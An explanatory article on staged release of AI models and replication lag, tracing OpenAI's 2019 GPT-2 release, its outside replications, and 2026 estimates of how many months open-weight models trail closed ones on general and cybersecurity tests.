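# How long withheld generative models stay scarce, and what that means for staged release

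## What are staged release and replication lag?

Staged release means widening access to an AI model in steps, with time between the steps to study how people use it and to prepare for misuse. A developer might begin with a small version of the model, or with a small group of users, and publish the full model months later. Developers mainly use staged release for generative models, which produce text, images, speech or other media. Replication lag is the time from a closed model's announcement or first release to the first model of comparable ability that anyone can download. The lag matters to staged release because holding a model back doesn't stop other companies, universities and hobbyists from developing their own. When one of them publishes a comparable model, the capability is no longer scarce, whatever stage the first developer has reached.

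### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A generative model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the model can turn a request into a useful output. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts. But the finished weights are only files, which cost very little to copy. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own or rented computers without asking the developer.

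An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The term is narrower than "open source", since most developers who publish weights keep their training code and data private. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) also distinguishes open models from closed ones by whether their weights are public, because a developer who publishes the weights gives up exclusive control over what is done with the model.

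The alternative is hosting, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests through a website or an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets other software use the model, and receive only the outputs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a host can still monitor use, limit the number of requests, investigate abuse, revoke an account, update the safeguards or shut the model down. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Anyone who has a copy can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), then share the altered version. The developer may never find out, because there is no central point for observing the use of downloaded models. Developers can embed watermarks or fingerprints to help trace copies, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) rates both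 as harder to sustain in open weights than behind an API.

Withdrawal shows the difference most plainly. In 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to pull two hosted models, the widely available Claude Fable and the restricted Claude Mythos, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, an analysis of 375 model releases. A host can do that from its own servers. Microsoft had a harder time with VibeVoice, a speech model that it opened to the public on August 25, 2025. Eleven days later it removed the text-to-speech code, and Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page gives the reason: people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated purpose. Copies survived. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* page still offers the larger version's weights, taken from a copy that another user had uploaded the day before the removal, along with working code from a community project. (That Microsoft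 removed those weights as well as the code is the studio's account; Microsoft's page mentions only the code.)

Removing a model from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face helps somewhat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that many casual misusers never find a model once it is delisted. Motivated people still find it.

### From fully closed to fully open

A developer can keep a model secret, release it in full, or choose one of several options in between. Solaiman (2023) reviewed five years of publicized systems and arranged these options in six levels in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

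| Level | What outsiders get | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More access over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Inputs and outputs through the developer's interface | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
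| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM |

Moving down the table, outside researchers can examine more and the developer can control less. Gating, which restricts access to approved users, can apply to both hosted and downloadable models. Developers can enforce it fairly well on hosted models, but researchers share downloaded files with colleagues, so Solaiman considers gated downloads a barrier, but not a reliable technical one.

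Staged release fits awkwardly as the second of the gradient's six levels. The other five describe what people can do with a model at a given moment, while staged release is a schedule for moving between them and can end at any of them. GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI published in four sizes over nine months of 2019, is listed in the table under staged release because of how it started, although it is downloadable today. The stages can differ in the size of the model, as with GPT-2, in who can use it, or in the form of access. Stability AI changed the form of access in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, first hosting the model and planning to release the weights afterwards.

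Publishing the weights is the only step on this route that a developer cannot reverse. It can still close a hosted model or cut access from a million users back to fifty testers. The weights may also leak before the developer publishes them, as Stable Diffusion's did 12 days after hosted access began.

Solaiman found no standard for how long a developer should wait between release steps. The wait is for watching malicious actors and studying potential harms, and substantial research of that kind generally takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A rival may well publish a comparable model in less time.

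### Five dates

The time others took to catch up with a closed model can be measured in several ways, because the model and its open counterpart together have at least five relevant dates.

The closed model first exists inside the company, sometimes well before any announcement, and outsiders seldom learn when. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. According to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*, the models behind the major chatbots stay internal for months.

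Next, the developer announces the model, and rivals learn that such a model is possible. Hosted access may follow, though a withheld model may never get that far. The access date can also vary by region. GovAI found that users in the European Union waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, while software developers in both places got the API at the same time.

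The fourth date is the day comparable open weights from another developer appear. The fifth is the day those weights, perhaps in compressed form, run on hardware that ordinary users have. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction between what is available and what is accessible. It calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight data-center chips even at reduced numerical precision, or about $200,000 before the cost of the servers. More recent models can need far more. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of its Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access, and recommends at least 64 such chips to run it.

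People can rent the chips, and the barrier also falls with time. Developers store weights at lower precision or use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests.

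*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) proposes that release records track four of these milestones for every model: announcement, hosted access, weights and actual deployment by a given kind of user. Measuring replication lag also requires the internal date and a second model for comparison.

An invented case shows how much the choice matters. A company has a model called Alder working internally on January 1. It announces Alder on March 1 and opens hosted access on May 1. On September 1, another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, which needs a rack of servers to run. A compressed version of that model runs on a gaming computer the following January 1.

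| Starting date | Until comparable weights appear | Until they run on a gaming computer |
|---|---|---|
| Alder works internally | 8 months | 12 months |
| The company announces it | 6 months | 10 months |
| Hosted access opens | 4 months | 8 months |

The lag in the table can be four months or twelve, depending on the start and end dates, and the right dates depend on the question. Counting from the internal date measures the company's whole technical lead. The announcement date suits a withheld model best, since the public withholding begins then and there may be no hosted access to count from. The hosted date matters for rivals who want to distill the model, because they need its outputs. The end date depends on who wants the substitute. An organized group that can rent servers has it on September 1, while someone with a home computer and little technical skill waits until January or longer.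 A figure for replication lag therefore means little without its starting date, and comparing two figures with different starting dates can mislead badly.

### When is a model "comparable"?

The fourth date depends partly on a judgment about which models count as comparable. An open-weight model is comparable to a closed one when it reaches the closed model's level on a named measure. It can be comparable on one measure and behind on another, so the lag depends on the measure used. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag of open language models at four months on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that combines many tests. On cybersecurity alone, the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

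Even on a single scale, the measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Test scores are noisy, so Epoch AI recalculated its index many times on random resamples of the data, and treated an open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of them. This lenient rule gives a lag of four months, but requiring the open model's main estimate to be higher gives six. The choice of tests probably also makes open models look stronger than they are. They tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones.

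In a decision about withholding a model, what matters is the capability that worries the developer, and a general index is at best a proxy for it. Commey defines a substitute by whether it is adequate for a specified capability, and gives the example of a model that can replace another for finding software flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion on its own. If a developer withholds a model for fear of autonomous intrusion, a rival that can only find flaws has not ended the lag.

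### Unmatched models and secret ones

Some closed models have no open counterpart yet. Their lag is right-censored, meaning that we know only that it is at least as long as the time since their release. For example, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that on June 17, 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, by scoring 51 on a widely used index. Claude Fable 5 stood at 60 that day and no open model had matched it, so only its minimum lag was known.

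Leaving out unmatched models biases the average lag downward, because the models that are hardest to copy are the most likely to be missing. Suppose that open developers matched three closed models after three, four and five months, and that a fourth is still unmatched after fourteen. The three matched models average four months. Including the fourth raises the average to at least six and a half months, and this minimum keeps rising until somebody matches the fourth model. An unmatched model released last week adds almost no information about the lag.

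Secrecy biases the figure in the same direction. If the company in the invented case had not announced Alder until August 1, outsiders would have counted a lag of one month from announcement to comparable weights, although the company had already held its lead for seven months. If the company had never announced the model, outsiders would have left it out of the count and compared open models with a frontier lower than the real one. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit in its own estimate, which covers only models with enough public test results, while leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons.

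### What the lag means for a stage

Withholding a model protects less once a comparable open model exists. An attacker who already has an adequate substitute loses nothing when a developer keeps its model closed. Commey adds that defenders may lose a useful tool, so withholding can delay them more than attackers.

An open rival weakens the case for withholding a model but does not settle whether to release it. Withholding may still protect against opportunistic misusers, who act only when a tool is easy to get and may not bother with an open model that needs a rack of servers. Policymakers often judge a release by its marginal risk, the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already make possible. By that standard, almost any release looks acceptable once a rival has published something nearly as good. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small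 increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each one seems tolerable.

Suppose the company in the invented case had planned to withhold Alder's weights for twelve months after the announcement. For the first six months, this would have delayed nearly everyone who wanted to run such a model outside the company's servers. From September, it would have delayed mainly people who could not rent or run a large machine. From January, it would no longer have delayed most of those people either. The final two months would have added very little delay, unless Alder could still do something dangerous that the open model could not.

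## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on February 14, 2019, but declined to publish the full version. It released larger and larger versions over the next 264 days, ending with the full one on November 5. By then a small team at Brown University had published a copy, and several other groups had made copies but kept them private.

### The decision in February

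GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and could continue an opening for a page or more in coherent prose. But it was unreliable and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI usually needed a few tries to get a good sample, and even on popular subjects such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, only about half the samples were reasonable.

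OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to produce misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. So it published only a much smaller version, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

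OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that some researchers could reproduce the results and publish them. It hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organizations could do so at first, and would give researchers more time to discuss the implications. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, describes the aim as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. By that standard, how soon a copy appeared and what people did in the meantime mattered more than whether one appeared at all.

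Commentators disagreed about the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching and research group fast.ai, focused on the case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but did not claim to know which side was right.

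### Four sizes in nine months

The February announcement included no timetable, only a promise to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. OpenAI began calling its approach staged release in May, when it published the next larger version of the model.

| Date in 2019 | Largest official weights | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million parameters | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
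| May | 355 million | The risk was well below the full model's, and many others could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | Partners had begun to study misuse and benefits |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | Readers found its text only slightly more credible, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI's earlier posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

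When OpenAI decided on the May release, it considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human help the model needed, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and whether there were signs of misuse. It also considered how soon others were likely to publish a similar model, so the schedule depended partly on competitors' progress from the start.

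While the public had the smaller models, OpenAI shared the larger ones with selected partners, of which there were four by August. Cornell University studied how susceptible people were to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still detect text from fine-tuned versions of the model. OpenAI also published a standard legal agreement that other developers could use to share unreleased models.

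OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets early access, partly because outsiders may suspect that auditors will keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access to the model. Middlebury doesn't seem to have kept quiet, since its findings were unflattering.

### What OpenAI and its partners found

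Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people believed articles written with GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group of readers judged the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had chosen which GPT-2 samples to show, as a disinformation team might, so unselected output would probably have done worse.

To inform OpenAI's final decision, Cornell surveyed people on how credible they found text from three sizes of GPT-2, using a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the last added only 0.19 points, less than a third of the previous gain. OpenAI said this small gain made it more inclined to release the full model. The survey probably did not capture all of the added risk, though. A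 larger model's text might be barely more credible but take fewer tries to produce, which would save a spammer a lot of work.

Researchers at Middlebury fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, and succeeded with all four. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, though not that any had done so.

Detection went less well. In August OpenAI estimated that a detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time to be useful, while the methods it had studied reached only the low to mid 90s. By November it had a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but said this wasn't accurate enough to use alone.

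For example, suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and its detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It catches 9,500 machine-written posts but also flags 49,500 human-written ones, so about five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990 human-written posts, and about nine in ten flags would be right.

OpenAI found that text from larger models was harder to detect, but that training detectors on such text made them more accurate and robust. One reason it gave for publishing the full model was that doing so would help with detection. Researchers could already get much of that help without the weights, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each combination of model size and generation setting, including the full model. But fine-tuning made detection harder, and to study fine-tuned versions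 researchers needed the weights, either as partners or after the public release.

The nine months produced a good deal of evidence about misuse and a free detector that OpenAI thought too weak to rely on. OpenAI also checked the model for gender, racial and religious bias, and published a summary of its limitations with the weights.

### A copy that fell short

In the spring of 2019, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in an attempt to replicate GPT-2. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his account of the work, shows how little money and experience it required. He had taught himself machine learning and had never worked with this type of model or with TPUs, Google's specialized AI chips. The project took around 200 hours, and he spent €600 to €800 on cloud services. Google lent him the chips for free through a program for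 researchers and, by his account, asked for no rigorous qualifications.

Leahy planned to publish the model on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He had already published a smaller model. It was slightly larger than OpenAI's 355-million-parameter version, which made it the largest GPT-2 model then available to the public.

The big model was much worse than the original. With OpenAI's help, Leahy tested its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words.

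| Test text | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA (passages from novels) | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank (mostly news) | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and had followed the published paper closely. But the paper left out training details, some of which he had to guess. He also used a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, because the usual one needed too much memory. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest official GPT-2, although he believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them.

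Leahy did not publish his copy. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff had left him unconvinced, but he changed his mind after talking to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Shlegeris persuaded him that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need an established habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. Leahy described his decision as mostly symbolic, since his copy was too weak to do much harm.

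### A copy that came close

In August, shortly after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published a 1.5-billion-parameter model called OpenGPT-2. They were master's students at Brown with no earlier experience in language modeling, and they worked with two other Brown researchers, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex.

The Brown team adapted the code for Grover, a similar model built by the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and kept most of its training settings. They built their dataset with modified public software, following OpenAI's description of how it had chosen web pages from links on Reddit. They used a component that OpenAI had published with the small GPT-2 models to convert the text into units the model could process. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated the market value of the computing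 used for training at about $50,000. Google provided the computing through the same program that had helped Leahy.

They justified publishing by arguing that keeping one more copy private would protect little when so many people could copy GPT-2. They also argued that defenders would benefit from having a large language model, since such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

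OpenGPT-2 was clearly better than Leahy's model. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, despite differences in the training text. They had tried several times to get details of the model and its evaluation from OpenAI, without success. The similar perplexities are good evidence that the copy predicted text about as well as GPT-2, but weaker evidence that it wrote long, coherent articles as well, since perplexity doesn't test that directly.

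### Was the lag six months?

OpenGPT-2 was released about six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. That is a fair estimate of the replication lag if a comparable model is one with the same number of parameters and similar perplexity. Other measures of comparability give different figures.

If Leahy had released his model on July 1 as planned, the lag by parameter count alone would have been only four and a half months. That figure would have been misleading, because his model was far worse than the one it copied. On the Cornell credibility scale, OpenAI itself nearly ended the scarcity in August, when it published a model that scored within 0.19 points of the full one. If the standard is a demonstrated match in long articles, OpenGPT-2 may not count at all. If no other public model met that standard either, the lag was at least 264 days, since it could no longer be measured after OpenAI released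 the full model on November 5.

From late August, anyone could download a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicted text about as well as GPT-2, and OpenAI noted in November that others had since released even larger models. OpenAI still kept to its plan for the last ten weeks or so, mainly to give future developers a complete staged release to learn from.

The six months are also a poor guide to later models. No open model matched GPT-3 for 23 months after its announcement in May 2020, according to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*.

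### Did withholding fail?

Those who think holding back GPT-2 failed can point out that two master's students could do what OpenAI had hoped would be hard. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, the Brown copy shows that a malicious actor with enough skill and computing power could have made one too. Such an actor would have had no reason to publish it or tell OpenAI, so nobody can rule out that this happened.

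But copying GPT-2 was probably harder in February than it looked in August. The Brown students relied heavily on code from the Grover team, which did not reveal its model until May. The students also had free computing and experienced colleagues. Leahy's result shows that hardware and a published paper were not always enough. Most people who might have sent spam with a ready-made model would not have spent months training one.

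The argument that holding back GPT-2 worked rests on the groups that could have published a copy but didn't. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 but knew of no public full-size model. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided against releasing a large version, and the Grover team held back its largest models at first. OpenAI said that both had explicitly adopted a staged approach like its own. The startup AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, noting that this matched the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. Some other developers seem to have treated the size of OpenAI's public releases as an informal limit on their own.

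It is harder to know how much of this was restraint. OpenAI did not name the five groups or say how good their copies were, and some groups may have kept theirs private for commercial reasons. Nvidia trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters that summer, but that doesn't show the company ever wanted to give it away. The count of five may also be too low, since OpenAI said it often didn't know whom to ask about unreleased work.

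Voluntary restraint is also fragile, because a single group can end it. Suppose that each group with a copy has a 90% chance of keeping it private for six months, and that the groups decide independently. The chance that all of them keep it private is 59% (0.9⁵) with five groups and 12% with twenty. In 2019 the groups did not decide independently, because they talked to OpenAI and watched one another, which probably made each more likely to wait. The Brown team, whose members thought that publishing would help defenders, still published.

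GPT-2 probably stayed scarce for six months both because it was hard to reproduce and because several capable groups chose to wait. Withholding it kept a ready-made model from people who couldn't train their own, but gave little protection against anyone able to train a copy in secret.

### Evidence of misuse

Before the full release, OpenAI found people discussing how GPT-2 might help with spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. By November the 774-million-parameter model had been public for over two months, and its text was almost as credible as the full model's. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far, but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

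That statement came with the full release, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards. No major campaign using GPT-2 became widely known later, but this is weak evidence that there were none, because nobody can monitor what people do with downloaded weights. A spammer who used the model well would also have been hard to detect.

If misuse was rare before and after November, withholding the full model probably prevented little harm. The most likely reason is that GPT-2 wasn't very useful to criminals, since a person still had to discard its bad samples. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more reliable and coherent. The case therefore gives a rough estimate of how long a withheld model stayed scarce in 2019, but not of how much harm the same delay would prevent with a more capable model.

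## How long have leading closed language models stayed ahead of open ones?

OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed ahead of open language models for almost two years, and GPT-4 for about 16 months. Most estimates from 2026 put the lag at three to seven months. On private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance, the lag is more like eight to ten months. The estimates differ partly because researchers use different tests and partly because they count the months differently.

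### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020 and kept the weights, offering the model only through an API. Ben Cottier's case studies for Rethink Priorities trace how long others took to match it. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months later, but kept its weights private and didn't publish a paper about it for another year. People outside the leading companies had to wait for Meta's OPT-175B, which appeared in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3.

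OPT-175B was a borderline match for GPT-3. Its accuracy averaged about 2% below GPT-3's on 14 benchmarks (standard tests), right at the cut-off that Cottier had chosen and described as somewhat arbitrary. It also wasn't strictly an open-weight model, because Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved. Cottier was 90% confident that on November 15, 2022, more than 29 months after GPT-3, there was still no clearly better model that anyone could download.

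OpenAI released GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B caught up a little over 16 months later, on July 23, 2024. In Epoch AI's October 2025 Capabilities Index (ECI) scores, Llama has 128 points and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 has 122. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released about six weeks before Llama, has 125. If it counts as a match, the lag was just under 15 months.

### Reading a lag off two curves

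GPT-3 and GPT-4 are single cases. To follow the lag over time, researchers usually plot test scores against date, with one line for the best closed score so far and another for the best open score. Both lines rise in steps because they move only when a model sets a new record. The vertical distance between the lines is the difference in ability on a given day, and the horizontal distance is the lag.

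Measuring the horizontal distance takes three steps:

1. Take the best open model and note its score.
2. Move left at that height to the date when a closed model first scored as high or higher.
3. Count the days between the two dates.

yaroslavvb writes this as D − T, where D is the open model's release date and T is the date from step 2.

The newest example is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses the Progress Index, a scale that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 337, on November 4, 2026. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, so the lag was 64 days. No better open model appeared over the next 29 days, so by December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model was then Claude Fable 5.2,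 which scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The lag grows by a day every day and drops when a better open model comes out. An estimate made on the day of such a release will usually be shorter than an average over the whole year.

A developer about to withhold a model needs to know how long that particular model will stay unmatched, which can differ widely from how far open models trail the closed frontier. GPT-4 went unmatched by open models for 16 months, until Llama 3.1 405B, yet Raschka puts Llama only 71 days behind the closed frontier on its release. Exactly 71 days earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-4o, which was only a little better than GPT-4. Llama passed GPT-4 and was about level with GPT-4o.

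The same thing happened on a smaller scale in 2026. In Epoch AI's scores from May, GPT-5 has 150.0 points. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, GLM-5.1, reached 149.9 on April 7, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on April 20 with 151.6. That was 256 days after GPT-5's release. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Kimi K2.6 had not matched, was only 153 days old. Open developers were about five months behind the frontier, while GPT-5 itself had stayed ahead for more than eight. (The scores are uncertain by several points, so a reader could reasonably count GLM-5.1 or an even earlier model as a tie.)

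### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI has published two averages for how far open models lag behind closed ones on the ECI. In October 2025 it found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it found an average of four months and 8 points for the year so far, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. The increase is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind, since the first average covers almost three years and the second covers only five months.

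Four months is about the shortest lag the data support for open models, and Epoch AI's stricter rule for catching up gives six. The gap in scores at a given time also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI compares that gap, 8 points, to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Other scales give similar figures. yaroslavvb used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to study 23 open models that each set a new record for open models. Their lag at release ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Raschka found a lag of 95 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, which puts American open models about three months behind Chinese ones.

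Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate for open models, measured the lag by task length instead of test scores. It used data from METR, a research group that estimates how long a task can take a human expert before a model fails at it half the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla found that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours and that open models trailed by 4.4 months. The closed models' task length doubled every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so open models could handle tasks about 0.57 times as long (1 ÷ 2^0.8), or roughly 5 to 7 hours.

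Mozilla also calculated that open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up with closed ones in about 11 months. Raschka's and Epoch AI's figures show no sign of that yet.

### Is the lag shrinking?

Closed models' lead is clearly shorter than in the days of GPT-3 and GPT-4. Since then, open models appear to be catching up if one starts measuring just before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and falling behind if one starts just after. R1 came out between yaroslavvb's widest gap, in December 2024, and the narrowest gap in a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, around January 2025. That analysis found that the gap has grown since.

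Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the time open developers take to catch up has halved with each generation of models. They used different tests for each generation because developers stop caring about a test once most models do well on it. By their measure, open developers took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable model for long tasks such as programming. But open developers took six months to match GPT-5.2, which came out 17 days after Opus 4.5. Three generations are not many from which to infer a steady halving when the results for two closed models released so close together differ this much.

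Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest generation, compared with every 120 days in the one before. At the newer pace, a three-month lag amounts to about two releases.

In *Prediction*, Dborin expected an open model at the frontier to come out on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind the frontier.

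### The lag in cybersecurity

Three groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones in hacking specifically. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tested two of the best open models in two ways.

The institute first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. A data analyst with little security training could do some of them, while others needed a decade of experience. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

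For the other test, AISI built simulated computer networks that a model had to break into by itself. One was a company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it had 32 steps, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

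AISI combined these results into a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than poor hacking. But an autonomous attacker also needs to plan, so seven months is probably the better figure for a developer who mainly fears autonomous attacks.

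Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated the gap using a version of the ECI made up of cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind the estimate. GLM-5.3, the best open model in October 2026, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

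This estimate looks longer than AISI's partly because Epoch AI counted up to October, while AISI counted from the closed model's release to the open model's release. GLM-5.3 was already out by August 21, when Cloutier and colleagues wrote about it, so Epoch AI's estimate includes at least eight weeks after the model's release. By AISI's method, the lag from GPT-5.4 to GLM-5.3 was at most about five and a half months.

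A third estimate falls in the same range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus found that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months, and that the length of hacking task the best models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were therefore about one doubling behind. The best closed models in the study completed tasks that would take an expert about three hours, which suggests about an hour and a half for open ones.

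With progress this fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. AISI also warned that its figure did not predict how soon open developers would match April's unusually large jump in hacking ability from GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, GLM-5.3 has since come within two points of GPT-5.5 and five of Mythos Preview.

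An open model can be dangerous well before it matches the leading closed models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did so for six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

### Public and private tests

In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, the length of the closed models' lead depended heavily on the choice of test. The analysts marked thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5%, and measured the time from when a closed model first crossed each threshold to when an open model did. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

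The most likely explanation is that open developers tune their models more closely to the public tests, or fail to remove all the test questions from the training data. Closed developers do this too, but they also learn how a model performs on real work from the complaints of their many paying customers.

Other factors may explain part of the difference. All three reasoning benchmarks were private, so the difference may partly reflect open models being weaker at reasoning. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes set the models up badly and lower their scores. A few of the private tests were also not fully private. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, which may have helped closed models reach its thresholds early. Eight to ten months could therefore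 be too long, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

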